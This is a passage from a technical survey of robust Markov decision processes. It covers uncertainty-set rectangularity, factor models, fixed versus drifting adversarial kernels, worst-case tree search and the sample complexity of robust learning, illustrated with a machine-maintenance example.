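The coin works as a hedge because a value of p that hurts the planner in one state helps in the other. A rectangular adversary could set p = 1 in s₀ and p = 0 in s₁, making the hedge useless. Because p links the states, if half of a clinic's patients start in each state, the policy with the best guaranteed average over all patients gives those who start in s₁ a worse individual guarantee than another policy could.

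### When dynamic programming gives the right answer

Without rectangularity, repeated robust Bellman updates still converge, but the limit may be too low. For the machine with linked bearings, the update in Working uses a breakdown probability of 0.3, and the update in Broken uses a repair probability of 0.5. The values converge to the solution for the rectangular set, which is 7.5 in Working and 6.14 in Broken, but the best guarantee from Working is 7.71.

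Grand-Clément shows which compact convex sets avoid this error. The limit equals the best guaranteed return for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the set is s-rectangular. The rewards may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

The proof relies on a condition called simultaneous solvability. Suppose every transition from s to s' under action a has an arbitrary number U(s, a, s'), and in each state the adversary minimises the sum over actions of the expected value of U. The condition holds if, for every U, a single kernel in the set achieves the minimum in all states at once. The bearings example violates it because the minimum requires loose bearings in Working and tight ones in Broken.

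If the condition fails for some U, a one-step problem with a discount factor of zero shows the error. The rewards are U, adjusted so that the planner's best policy is to choose all actions with equal probability and it cannot avoid the affected ones. The Bellman operator takes the minimum in each state separately, but the adversary must use one kernel for all states, so the true guarantee is higher than the operator's value.

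If the condition holds, every linear function has the same minimum over the set as over its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Two compact convex sets with this property are identical. Otherwise the extension would contain a kernel outside the set, and a plane could separate that kernel from the set. Some linear function would then have a lower minimum over the extension than over the set.

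For problems with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set has a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, for all rewards and discount factors, exactly when the set is s-rectangular. If that policy must also be deterministic, the set must be (s,a)-rectangular. For sets that are not convex, the corresponding statements about dynamic programming and deterministic policies apply to the convex hull. For example, suppose four kernels form the corners of a square and the kernel at the centre is added. The five kernels no longer form a product, but this causes no problem because the centre is never the only worst case.

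*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes that it is "hopeless" to look for other models that dynamic programming can solve in all generality. The theorem guarantees that, for each non-rectangular convex set, dynamic programming fails for some rewards, but the rewards in a given application may not be among them.

### Rewards that do not depend on the next state

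The theorem does not apply to some linked models if the reward has the form r(s, a), as it does for the machine. In an ordinary MDP, this restriction loses no generality, because the planner can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its expected value. In a robust MDP, the expected value depends on the unknown kernel, so the replacement changes the problem.

When rewards have the form r(s, a), a row of the kernel affects the return only through the average Σ P(s' | s, a)V(s'). All states share the same V, so in every state the adversary lowers the return by moving probability towards the same low-value next states. If rewards also depend on the next state, the same move can lower the return from one state and raise it from another, so the adversary's goals in different states can conflict.

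The restriction doesn't remove every conflict. For example, looser bearings still make Broken more likely after a run but less likely after a repair. The planner needs a set in which, for any V, one kernel is the worst in every state at once. Grand-Clément's notes show that dynamic programming then gives the right answer. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a necessary and sufficient condition of this kind, which researchers can use to check new models.

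### Factor models

The best-known sets of this type are factor models. Each row is a weighted average of r shared probability distributions, called factors:

P(s' | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s').

The planner knows the weights uᵢ(s, a), which are non-negative and sum to one. The factors wᵢ are unknown, but each lies in a known set 𝒲ᵢ. The set of kernels is r-rectangular if the adversary can choose each factor independently of the others.

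The dusty factory fits this form. One factor leads to Broken with an unknown probability d between 0.25 and 0.75. A run takes its next state from this factor with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the machine working, so the breakdown probability is 0.4d, between 0.1 and 0.3. A repair also uses the factor with probability 0.4 and otherwise succeeds with probability 1/3, so its overall success probability is 0.6 − 0.4d, which falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as d rises.

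To solve a factor model, the planner adds one intermediate state for each factor. An action a in state s first leads to factor i with the known probability uᵢ(s, a), and the adversary then picks the distribution wᵢ of the next state. Since each factor has its own state, the enlarged problem is (s,a)-rectangular, and robust value iteration solves it with a discount factor of √γ for each half-step. Each sweep solves only r inner problems, one per factor, instead of one for every state-action pair. There is a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

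Goh and colleagues (2018) used factor models for patients' health and showed how to evaluate a given policy under certain assumptions. Goyal and Grand-Clément showed how to compute the best policy, and believed theirs was the first efficient solution for an uncertainty set that links transition probabilities in different states.

The method assumes that the factors vary independently and that rewards do not depend on the next state. If the factors can be linked, any uncertainty set can be written as a factor model with a separate factor for every row, and the problem is NP-hard again. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards can depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. In his proof, the states include the nodes of a graph, and every step draws the next node from the same unknown distribution. A move between two connected nodes earns 0, and any other move,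 including staying put, earns 1. The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other. If this group has k nodes, the expected reward per step is 1/k, so computing the worst case would also give k, which is NP-hard to find.

Goyal and Grand-Clément obtain the weights and the nominal factors from the estimated kernel by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Using few factors keeps the problem small but may describe the kernel poorly. The guarantee does not cover errors in the weights.

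Goyal and Grand-Clément tested the method on two example MDPs. Small changes in the parameters could sharply reduce the ordinary policy's return. The robust policy from the factor model had a higher return than the robust policy from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal kernel. They concluded that the factor model is less conservative.

However, the links between states cannot explain this advantage. Grand-Clément proves that when rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a factor set as over that set's (s,a)-rectangular extension. For any V, the adversary makes each factor as bad as possible, which makes every row as bad as possible because the weights are non-negative. In the dusty factory, always running guarantees 5.78 whether or not the adversary has to use the same d for runs and repairs. The s-rectangular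 set in the experiments must therefore have allowed different rows, as well as letting the states vary independently.

A factor model can still be worth building, because estimating a few factors from pooled data may narrow the range of each row, and solving fewer inner problems saves computation. But once the planner knows which rows are possible, the corresponding rectangular set gives the same policy and guarantee. Grand-Clément suggests that working with rectangular sets directly may be easier.

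### Limits on how often the kernel can deviate

Rectangular sets can also be pessimistic because they let every estimate be badly wrong at once. Suppose a planner estimates the rows of 20 states independently, and each estimate has a 5% chance of a large error. The chance of more than three large errors is only about 1.6%, but a rectangular set allows large errors in all 20 rows.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed limiting the number of deviations, in a model they called "lightning does not strike twice". The adversary uses the nominal row except on at most k occasions, when he may pick any other row in 𝒫(s, a). To plan against him, the planner adds the number of remaining deviations j to the state. With q₀ as the nominal row, the values satisfy

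Vⱼ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min{ Σ q₀(s')Vⱼ(s'), min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ q(s')Vⱼ₋₁(s') } ].

The first term in the braces is the adversary's result if he saves the deviation for later, and the second is his result if he uses it now. V₀ is the ordinary value function for the nominal kernel. The planner solves for V₀, then V₁, and so on up to Vₖ, which multiplies the number of states by k + 1.

Suppose the machine's repairs still succeed half the time, and a deviation raises the probability of a breakdown in one run from 0.1 to 0.3.

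| Deviations left | Guaranteed return | Action when working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.59 | run |
| 1 | 8.31 | run |
| 3 | 7.87 | run |
| 5 | 7.55 | run |
| 6 or more | 7.50 | service |

The adversary always deviates on the next run because discounting makes later damage smaller. With six deviations left, running the machine would guarantee only 7.42, so the owner services it instead. The owner keeps doing so forever because servicing uses up no deviations.

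The model assumes the planner can see when a deviation has happened. But the machine's owner sees only whether a run ended in a breakdown, which can happen under either probability. This doesn't matter in the example if there are at most five deviations, because the best policy is to run the machine however many are left. In other problems the best action changes as the deviations are used up, and a planner who cannot count them cannot follow the computed policy.

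A later generalisation, k-rectangularity, covers problems with a fixed number of steps in which no state occurs twice. After each step, the planner works out which kernels are still possible for the remaining states, given the rows the adversary has already used. If at most k different sets of kernels can remain for any group of states, the planner can add the current set to the state and use dynamic programming. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because past rows don't affect which future rows are possible, while a limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1. This model again assumes that the planner sees the rows themselves. Grand-Clément also warns that k can be very large, for instance when the uncertainty set is a union of several s-rectangular sets, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons.

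### Policy gradients for general sets

When no special structure is available, the planner can search for a good policy step by step. A policy gradient method describes the policy by adjustable numbers, such as the probability of each action in each state, and changes them in the direction that increases the return. The robust version alternates between two tasks:

1. Find the worst kernel in the set for the current policy.
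2. Hold that kernel fixed and change the policy slightly to increase its return there.

If the worst kernel is unique, Danskin's theorem implies that the second step follows the gradient of the worst-case return. Neither step requires a rectangular set, but the first step is the NP-hard evaluation problem, so in practice the planner often has to use gradients to search for the kernel too.

That search can stop before it reaches the worst case. For the boat with w between 0.2 and 0.9, a search that starts at w = 0.4 moves down to 0.2 and returns a success probability of 0.16, although the true worst case is 0.09. Every kernel the search finds gives an upper bound on the policy's guarantee, so an incomplete search makes the policy look safer than it is. Restarting from random points makes this error less likely, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find the worst kernel for every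 set.

Even if the planner can always find the worst kernel, the guarantee for the second task is weaker than for robust value iteration. With suitably small steps, the policy approaches one that no small change can improve. For a convex s-rectangular set, such a policy is globally optimal if every state has a positive starting probability, because any average of the policy's worst rows in a state is also a worst choice there. If several worst kernels favor different changes to the policy, some average of them is therefore a single worst kernel under which the policy is already optimal. No policy can guarantee more than the best return under that kernel, which this policy achieves.

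This argument fails for linked states. If the boat's w lies between 0.2 and 0.8, both ends are worst cases with a success probability of 0.16, but their average, w = 0.5, is not a worst case because it gives 0.25. The search may therefore settle on a policy that is only locally best. Policy gradients can be tried on general problems and often produce a usable policy, but the policy's return isn't certified unless the planner can evaluate it in some other way.

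### Are rectangular sets too conservative?

Goyal and Grand-Clément call rectangular sets "quite conservative" for many applications, and Ou and Bi observe that rectangularity often fails in practice. The examples above support this criticism. In the boat's two channels, a rectangular adversary combines w = 0.2 in the first with w = 0.9 in the second, which gives a success probability of 0.02 instead of 0.09. On a route with three such pairs, all with the same current, the probabilities would be 0.000008 and about 0.0007, so the ratio between them would grow from about 5 to about 90.

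The usual defense of rectangular sets is that one containing the linked set still gives a valid lower bound that the planner can compute. A low bound does no harm if the planner only wants to choose between policies and the pessimism affects them all equally. Computing the exact worst case over a general linked set may be impossible.

But the pessimism usually does not affect all policies equally. The rectangular bound is exact for servicing the machine but 1.00 too low for running it, so the owner chooses servicing. That policy is worse under every possible kernel, by 1.09 with tight bearings and 0.21 with loose ones, even though the lower bound is correct.

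A planner can bound the loss from ignoring the link without solving the NP-hard problem. For any kernel in the linked set, the best return under that kernel is an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee, and an ordinary MDP solver can compute it. The bound is 7.71 for loose bearings, and the rectangular solution guarantees 7.5, so ignoring the link lowers the guarantee by at most 0.21. If the bound for some kernel is close to the rectangular policy's guarantee, that guarantee is nearly the best available. If the gap is large for every kernel the planner tries, modelling the link may be worth the extra work, particularly when a shared cause makes some states better and others worse.

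## Fixed, changing and drifting transition models

So far the adversary has usually picked one kernel before the start and kept it. This could describe the machine if its bearings were fitted loosely on the first day and the fit hasn't changed since, which would make the kernel unknown but fixed. But the kernel may change at every step if the breakdown probability depends on material that varies from run to run, or drift at a limited rate if the probability rises as the bearings wear.

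Suilen and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic uncertainty by whether nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones. Older papers often leave this unspecified, and the word "rectangular" does not determine it. Ou and Bi list static, dynamic and nested definitions of rectangularity and report that researchers have not agreed on one.

### What a planner can learn from a fixed kernel

Grand-Clément's example shows how much the distinction can matter. It has two possible kernels, and the planner doesn't know which of two actions leads to the good state. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses between the actions by coin toss at every visit to the start and guarantees a return of 2.37. A planner who tosses the coin only once, and learns from where the chosen action leads, guarantees 4.29.

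A planner who knew the right action from the start would get 4.74, so the learner loses only 0.45, which is half of the first reward. This loss hardly grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the learner guarantees 49.25 out of a possible 49.75, while the coin tosser guarantees 24.87.

If the adversary can swap the two actions at any time, he can wait for the learner's first visit and then swap them. The learner then picks the wrong action forever and expects only 0.45. The coin tosser still gets 2.37. No policy can guarantee more than 2.37, because at each visit the adversary can make the planner's likelier action the wrong one, whatever the planner has seen before. Letting the kernel change therefore has the same effect here as adding every kernel between the two.

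Using history can help even when it cannot raise the guarantee. Suppose the machine's p is fixed somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. This set is convex and (s,a)-rectangular, so no policy with memory guarantees more than the 7.5 from servicing. But the owner could run the machine until its first breakdown and service it after that. He would get 8.17 if p is 0.1 and 7.18 if it is 0.3. Many owners would accept a guarantee 0.32 lower in exchange for 0.67 more in the good case, but the max-min criterion ranks policies only by their worst case.

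### What a changing adversary sees

If the kernel can change, the planner has to decide what the adversary knows when he picks the kernel for a step. Grand-Clément considers three cases, in which the adversary has seen the current state and action, only the current state, or neither. In all three, he knows the earlier states and actions, and he must choose each step's kernel from the same set 𝒫.

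An adversary who has seen the current state only needs to choose rows for that state. He can use loose bearings while the machine works and tight ones while it is broken, so constraints linking the rows of different states no longer restrict him. Grand-Clément shows that the planner can then replace 𝒫 with its s-rectangular extension, or with its (s,a)-rectangular extension if the adversary has also seen the action.

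A stationary policy then has the same guarantee whether the adversary can change kernels over time or must keep one kernel from the extension. Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, as in robust policy iteration. Some stationary choice of rows is optimal in that MDP, so the adversary gains nothing by varying the rows over time.

For the planner, some stationary policy is always optimal against these adversaries, even if the set is not convex. Whether a fixed adversary would give the same value depends on the set:

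- With a compact (s,a)-rectangular set, fixed and changing adversaries give the same value.
- With a compact and convex s-rectangular set, they also give the same value, provided that the changing adversary does not see the current action.
- With a non-convex s-rectangular set, a planner with memory may guarantee more against a fixed kernel, as in the example with two kernels.
- With a set that links different states, even a stationary policy may guarantee more against a fixed kernel.

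Whether the adversary can see the current action matters for the machine with settings A and B, where the adversary can raise one breakdown probability to 0.3 or both to 0.2. Choosing the setting by coin toss guarantees 7.53 whether or not the probabilities change, as long as the adversary cannot see the coin. Strict alternation guarantees 7.46 against a fixed kernel. An adversary that can change the probabilities lowers this guarantee to 6.71, because it knows which setting comes next and raises that setting's breakdown probability to 0.3 every time.

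These results are also relevant to the complaint that rectangular sets are too conservative. A rectangular set allows the bearings to have one fit during a run and another during a repair. No machine can behave this way if the fit never changes, but if the fit can change between a run and a repair, a planner who assumes the same fit in all states is overconfident.

### An adversary who cannot see the current state

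In the remaining version, the adversary picks a whole kernel before seeing the current state. This restriction matters only for uncertainty sets that link states. For s-rectangular sets, the adversary can prepare a choice for each state in advance and does equally well without seeing the current one.

For linked sets, his problem resembles a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker does not see the state and acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each state. Here the adversary is the one in the dark. His belief about the current state is the row that he himself chose for the previous state and action. If the planner follows a stationary policy π, the adversary's best result w from a belief b satisfies

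w(b) = min over P in 𝒫 of Σ b(s) Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ w(P(· | s, a)) ],

with the sums over states s and actions a. Grand-Clément proves that repeated updates converge to the only solution. In general the update has to cover a continuum of beliefs, but in the bearings example only a few matter. Starting from a working machine, the adversary picks loose bearings, which make a breakdown more likely. He then believes that the machine is broken with probability 0.3, and tight bearings do more damage at that belief because they make repairs fail. When he thinks a broken machine is unlikely, he goes back to loose ones.

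| What the adversary knows when he picks the fit | Guarantee from always running | Better than servicing (7.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| He picks one fit at the start and keeps it | 7.71 | yes |
| Earlier states and actions only | 7.63 | yes |
| The current state, with or without the action | 6.71 | no |

The difference between a fixed and a changing kernel can be much larger than this. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process has two states and a single action, and it earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel always leads to the first state and another to the second, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the two. An adversary who alternates between the kernels can make the process move at every step, so it earns nothing. For γ = 0.9, an adversary who must keep one mixture throughout cannot push the return below 4.99.

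The planner may also need a policy that depends on time. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the process starts in one of two states at random and every later transition is certain, so the adversary is unsure of the state only at the first step. A stationary policy guarantees at most 0.3, while a policy that uses a different mix of actions at the first step guarantees 0.3125.

### When the robust Bellman equation can be trusted

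In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) classify these cases by what the planner and the adversary can each use: the full history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. This gives nine combinations for each type of uncertainty set. They ask in which of these combinations the solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the best guaranteed return.

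The equation is right in all nine combinations for (s,a)-rectangular sets, and also for convex s-rectangular sets if the planner can randomise. For non-convex s-rectangular sets, it can fail in the two combinations where the adversary has to keep one kernel while the planner can use either the history or the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to learning. If the planner can learn something about the adversary and use it later, the equation gives too low a value because it treats every step as a new game.

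More combinations fail if the planner cannot randomise. In the example with two kernels, always choosing the same action guarantees nothing. If the kernel is fixed, alternating between the actions guarantees 2.12 at γ = 0.9, because every other visit then goes right. An adversary who can change the kernel reduces this guarantee to zero.

For a planner who faces a fixed kernel and can remember the past, Wang and colleagues propose a learning policy in place of the Bellman solution. The policy explores, estimates the kernel from the history and acts on the estimate. Its guarantee approaches the best possible one as the effective horizon grows. A long horizon helps because, as in the example above, the planner gives up some reward once to learn the kernel and benefits for the rest of the run.

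They also give a reason to choose a changing adversary when nothing is actually changing. A real system may contain variables that neither the planner nor the simulator records. If unmeasured humidity affects the machine, the breakdown probability seems to the owner to depend on the past, because a recent breakdown suggests a humid week. No single kernel over Working and Broken can describe such a machine, but an adversary whose choices depend on the history can.

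### Drift at a limited rate

An adversary who may jump anywhere in the set at every step is a poor model of wear. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, limit the speed of change instead. They write pₜ(· | s, a) for the row at time t and require that

W(pₜ(· | s, a), pᵤ(· | s, a)) ≤ L |t − u|

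for all times t and u, where W is the Wasserstein distance and L is the maximum drift per step. They put a similar limit on the rewards. The planner knows the current kernel, which they call a snapshot, but not how it will evolve. Their examples are a glider in a changing atmosphere and a vehicle in traffic, where measuring present conditions is easier than forecasting them.

If the snapshot is from time 0, the row at time t must lie within Lt of it. This gives a separate uncertainty set 𝒫ₜ(s, a) for every step, and the sets widen with time. The planner works backwards from a distant step with

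Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min over q in 𝒫ₜ(s, a) of Σ q(s') Vₜ₊₁(s') ].

The solution is a time-indexed plan, which may prescribe different actions in the same state at different times.

The widening sets are slightly too large. They allow p to be 0.15 at step 5 and 0.04 at step 6, although p can move by only 0.01 per step. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept this because enforcing the limit between successive steps would link the adversary's choices over time and make the problem much harder. The guarantee remains valid because the larger sets contain every path that respects the limit.

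Suppose the machine's p is 0.1 at step 0 and can rise by at most 0.01 per step until it reaches 0.3. From step 20 on, the worst-case p is 0.3, so the owner services the machine, and a working machine is worth 7.5. Working backwards from there, we find that running is better than servicing whenever the worst-case p for that step is below about 0.204. The worst-case p is 0.20 at step 10 and 0.21 at step 11, so the owner plans to run the machine through step 10 and service it from step 11 on.

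| Plan | Guaranteed return under the drift limit | Return if p stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always service | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Always run | 7.82 | 8.59 |
| Run through step 10, then service | 7.97 | 8.26 |
| Measure p at every step and plan again | 7.97 | 8.59 |

If a planner uses one fixed set, from 0.1 to 0.3, for the whole future, it will service from the start. This is the worst plan in the table because the set allows the full damage immediately, although that damage takes twenty steps to build up.

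*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses fixed sets of this kind. Transitions and rewards may vary over time, and each can deviate from a nominal model by a fixed amount, independently for every state and action. Such a set covers any change in the model that stays within it, with no added penalty compared with a fixed kernel, but it cannot exploit a limit on how fast the model changes.

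The advantage of widening sets shrinks as the discount factor γ rises, because more of the return comes from steps at which the set has already reached its full width. At γ = 0.99, servicing forever is worth 75, and running is better only in steps 0 through 7. Each of those eight steps gains less than 0.25, so the return guaranteed by the time-indexed plan is less than 2 above that of always servicing.

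### Planning again at every step

The last row of the table combines guarding with adapting. The owner measures p, computes a time-indexed plan, carries out only its first action and then starts again with a new measurement. If p is still 0.1, the new sets start there again and he keeps running. His guarantee cannot get worse, because every path that stays within the drift limit from the new measurement was already possible under the old one.

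In this example, the owner doesn't need the widening sets if he can measure p. If he planned at each step as if p would stay constant, he would still run when p is 0.20 and service when p is 0.21. Running today does not prevent him from servicing tomorrow, so he doesn't have to account for tomorrow's risk in today's decision.

That changes when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose the owner must choose at step 0 between running for ever and servicing for ever, and p can rise by 0.05 per step. Running is worth 8.59 under the snapshot, but only 7.16 if p rises as fast as it can, which is less than the 7.5 he would get from servicing. New measurements don't help him because he can't change his choice.

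Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested this kind of situation on a small grid with a goal on each side of the starting cell and holes that end the episode with a reward of −1. The goal on the right is nearer. At first every move works as intended, but over time, an agent moving left or right may slip up or down into a hole. A setting ε determines which side becomes slippery, from only the left at ε = 0 to only the right at ε = 1.

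They compared three planners. One replanned at every step from the current snapshot, one was given the true future kernels, and one used their worst-case method, RATS (Risk-Averse Tree-Search). The snapshot planner always started towards the near goal, so it did well when the left side became slippery and badly when the right side did. RATS started towards the far goal, and its return varied much less with ε. It also had the best average return over the worst 5% of runs, better even than the planner given the future kernels, which maximised the ordinary average.

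The experiment shows the expected effect, but on a problem that suits the method. An early move commits the agent to one side, and the tests varied only how the slipperiness was divided between the sides. The drift limit of L = 1 is also very loose. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the adversary can divert every move by a whole cell after one step.

RATS builds a tree of all possible futures up to a chosen depth. Working back from the bottom of the tree to the first action, it takes the maximum over the planner's actions and the worst case over nature's choices. At the bottom, it uses an estimate of the remaining value. Any error in this estimate shrinks by a factor of γ per level, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, an estimate of zero causes an error of at most γᵈ/(1 − γ) at depth d. For γ = 0.9, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires 44 levels. Each level multiplies the number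 of branches by the number of states times the number of actions, which would give about 10²⁶ branches for the machine. Working backwards through a table with one value per state and step avoids this growth, so tree search makes sense mainly when there are too many states to list and a short look-ahead is enough.

RATS also takes a shortcut when it computes the worst row, moving the same fraction of every outcome's probability to the worst next state. This is exact if the model has only two states, but otherwise it can miss the true worst case. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 2, a third state is worth 0, and all three are one unit apart. With a radius of 0.1, the shortcut lowers the average value from 6 to 5.4, but moving 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst lowers it to 5.0. In such cases the value RATS computes is too high to be a guarantee.

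### Tracking the change from data

The machine's owner usually cannot measure p and has to infer it from breakdowns. This takes time, and p keeps changing in the meantime. Much research concentrates on this problem without considering a worst case.

Much of this work sets a variation budget, which limits the total change in the kernel over T episodes. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) studies many processes that change state whether or not the planner acts on them. For each process, it limits the L1 change in any row of the kernel between successive episodes to V/T, where V is the budget. Lecarpentier and Rachelson limit the rate of change in much the same way. A limit on only the total is weaker, because the whole change could happen at once. In the machine example, p could then jump from 0.1 to 0.3 at step 1, and the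 best guarantee would fall from 7.97 to 7.63.

Researchers judge tracking methods by dynamic regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the best possible return under that episode's kernel and the learner's return. In a rough calculation, a learner who estimates the kernel from the last w episodes has a sampling error proportional to 1/√w and a lag proportional to wV/T, where V is the budget and T is the number of episodes. Setting w proportional to (T/V)^(2/3) balances the two and makes the error per episode proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), so the total regret grows like V^(1/3) T^(2/3). If the budget stays fixed, the average regret per episode goes to zero as T grows.

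A regret bound limits the total loss over many episodes but does not separately limit the loss in any one episode. A robust value is a lower limit on the expected return from the first step onwards. An owner with a thousand cheap machines may care about the regret bound, while an owner whose only machine must last the winter needs the robust value.

Whether the owner can track p depends on how fast it drifts. Suppose p is near 0.2 and rises by 0.01 with every run. The average over the last w runs has a sampling error of about 0.4/√w and lags behind p by about 0.005w. The best window is about 15 runs, with a typical error of 0.125, which is more than half of the rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The owner can therefore learn almost nothing useful in time by counting breakdowns on one machine. If p rose a hundred times more slowly, he could average over about 320 runs and reduce the error to 0.03.

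Sudden changes call for a different method. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe work going back to Choi and colleagues (1999) on hidden-mode MDPs, in which the process makes unobserved switches between a few fixed kernels. Several later methods try to detect a switch and then replan or change to another stored policy. Jaulmes and colleagues (2005) instead gave recent transitions more weight than old ones, which does not require deciding when a change occurred.

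Detection also takes time. If p jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, each run adds on average 0.154 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the new value. An efficient detector that raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 runs needs roughly log(1,000)/0.154, or 45 runs, to detect the jump. At γ = 0.9, the owner has by then lost almost all of the 0.79 that he would lose by never switching to servicing.

### When to adapt and when to guard

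Adapting works well when data arrive quickly compared with the drift and mistakes are easy to correct. Guarding is more useful when the damage comes before the evidence, or when an early decision limits later ones. The planning horizon matters too. A detection delay of 45 runs is too long at γ = 0.9, but it matters much less to an owner who plans over thousands of runs.

The two approaches can also interfere with each other. An owner who guards by servicing the machine stops learning about p, so he will not notice if new bearings bring p back to 0.1. He has to run the machine now and then to find out, but such tests do not improve a worst-case plan if p may have risen again by the time he uses the result.

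The data can determine the centre of the set, and the drift limit how fast it widens. Suppose the owner has 100 identical machines that wear at the same rate, and the breakdown probability p can rise by at most 0.01 per step. Over the last four steps he has recorded 40 breakdowns in 400 runs, a rate of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.061 for sampling error at the 95% level. The data are 2.5 steps old on average, so drift adds up to another 0.025. The upper limit for p is therefore 0.186 now, 0.196 at the next step and 0.206 at the one after that.

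The owner can run the machines now and at the next step, but he should plan to service them after that unless new data lower the limit. If the observed rate stays at 0.1, each new batch of runs resets the limit to 0.186 and he never has to service them. With only one machine and its last 15 runs, the sampling term alone is 0.32, so he services the machine whatever the log contains. As before, the 95% level applies to a single calculation, not to the whole series when he repeats the calculation at every step.

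This set still depends on a drift limit that the owner has to supply, and the same 400 runs give little evidence of how fast p could rise next month. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) studied a related problem in which the adversary controls the transitions of some state-action pairs and the planner does not know which. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe it, their method learns from experience how far the adversary can alter the model and approaches the max-min policy for that degree of control. Such a method can only learn from changes that have already happened, so if a machine's bearings have never worn out, an engineer has to supply the drift limit.

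## Learning a robust policy from data

So far the planner has known the set of kernels before computing a policy. Suppose instead that the owner has only the radius, which an engineer supplies as a limit on how far the real machine can differ from a simulated one, and must learn the nominal kernel from samples. All his data then come from the nominal kernel, but his guarantee depends on the worst kernel within the radius, from which he has no samples.

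The sample complexity is the number of samples a method needs in order to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible. In the formulas below, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), or the episode length if the process runs for a fixed number of steps. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

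### Estimating a worst case from nominal samples

The dual of the inner problem makes learning possible. For a total-variation set of radius σ around the row q₀, the adversary's minimum equals

max over α of [ Σ q₀(s') min{V(s'), α} − σ(α − min V) ].

The first term is the nominal average with values capped at α. The second is the loss from moving probability σ from states valued at α to the worst state. In the earlier example, an action led with equal probability to states worth 10 and 2, and a third state was worth 0. With σ = 0.1, the best α is 10, and the formula gives 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5, which matches the direct calculation.

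A learner can estimate the first term by averaging over sampled next states. The chi-square dual uses the nominal average of the cut-off values minus √(σ × their nominal variance), and the KL dual uses the nominal average of exp(−V/λ). None of these estimates requires samples from the worst kernel. But the total-variation formula also contains min V, the lowest value of any state, including states that the nominal row never reaches, so the learner must get that value from another source.

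The simplest method estimates q₀ by the observed frequencies and runs robust value iteration on the result. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) points out that the estimated worst-case value is biased, because it is not a linear function of the frequencies. On average it is too high, and so too optimistic. For example, a chi-square radius of 0.444 allows the machine's breakdown probability to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. With only ten sampled runs, the estimated worst-case probability averages about 0.25, partly because about a third of such samples contain no breakdowns and give an estimate of zero.

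### A simulator that answers any query

In the easiest data setting, the learner has a simulator that samples the next state for any chosen state and action. Solving the non-robust problem then takes about H³SA/ε² samples, and no method can do better.

Panaganti and Kalathil's bounds for robust learning were larger. They were H⁴S²A/ε² for total variation, the same with an extra factor that grows with the radius for chi-square, and a bound with a factor of exp(H) for KL. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives about H⁴S²A/(ρ²ε²) for (s,a)-rectangular sets of radius ρ, and generally more for s-rectangular sets. That bound goes to infinity as ρ goes to zero, even though the problem approaches an ordinary MDP, so it cannot be tight for small sets. The paper also shows that the estimated robust value is approximately normal around the true value, with an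 error that shrinks like 1/√n.

The second factor of S comes from the method of proof. The learner estimates the transition rows and computes the value function from the same samples, so the two errors are not independent. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore bound the error for every possible value function at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the extra factor with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the value function with one that does not depend on the samples for a given row. Their bounds are H² min{H, 1/σ}SA/ε² for total variation and H⁴(1 + σ)SA/ε² for chi-square. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also removes a factor of S for (s,a)-rectangular total-variation sets and a factor of SA for s-rectangular ones. For small enough sets, its bound equals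 the one for ordinary MDPs.

These formulas describe how the number of samples grows, but they don't predict how many a particular problem needs. For the machine, with a total-variation radius of 0.05 around p = 0.1, running guarantees 8.03 and servicing guarantees 7.5. Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem requires about 70 million samples of each state-action pair to get within 0.5 of the best guarantee with 95% confidence, but with 100 simulated runs, the owner chooses the right plan with 96% probability.

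Panaganti and Kalathil also tested their method on a gambling problem in which a player bets on coin flips until he has $100 or nothing. They trained it on a coin that came up heads with probability 0.6. As they lowered this probability in testing, the ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply, and the robust policy did consistently better. With enough samples, the learned robust policy performed almost as well as the exact one.

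### Why the shape of the set matters

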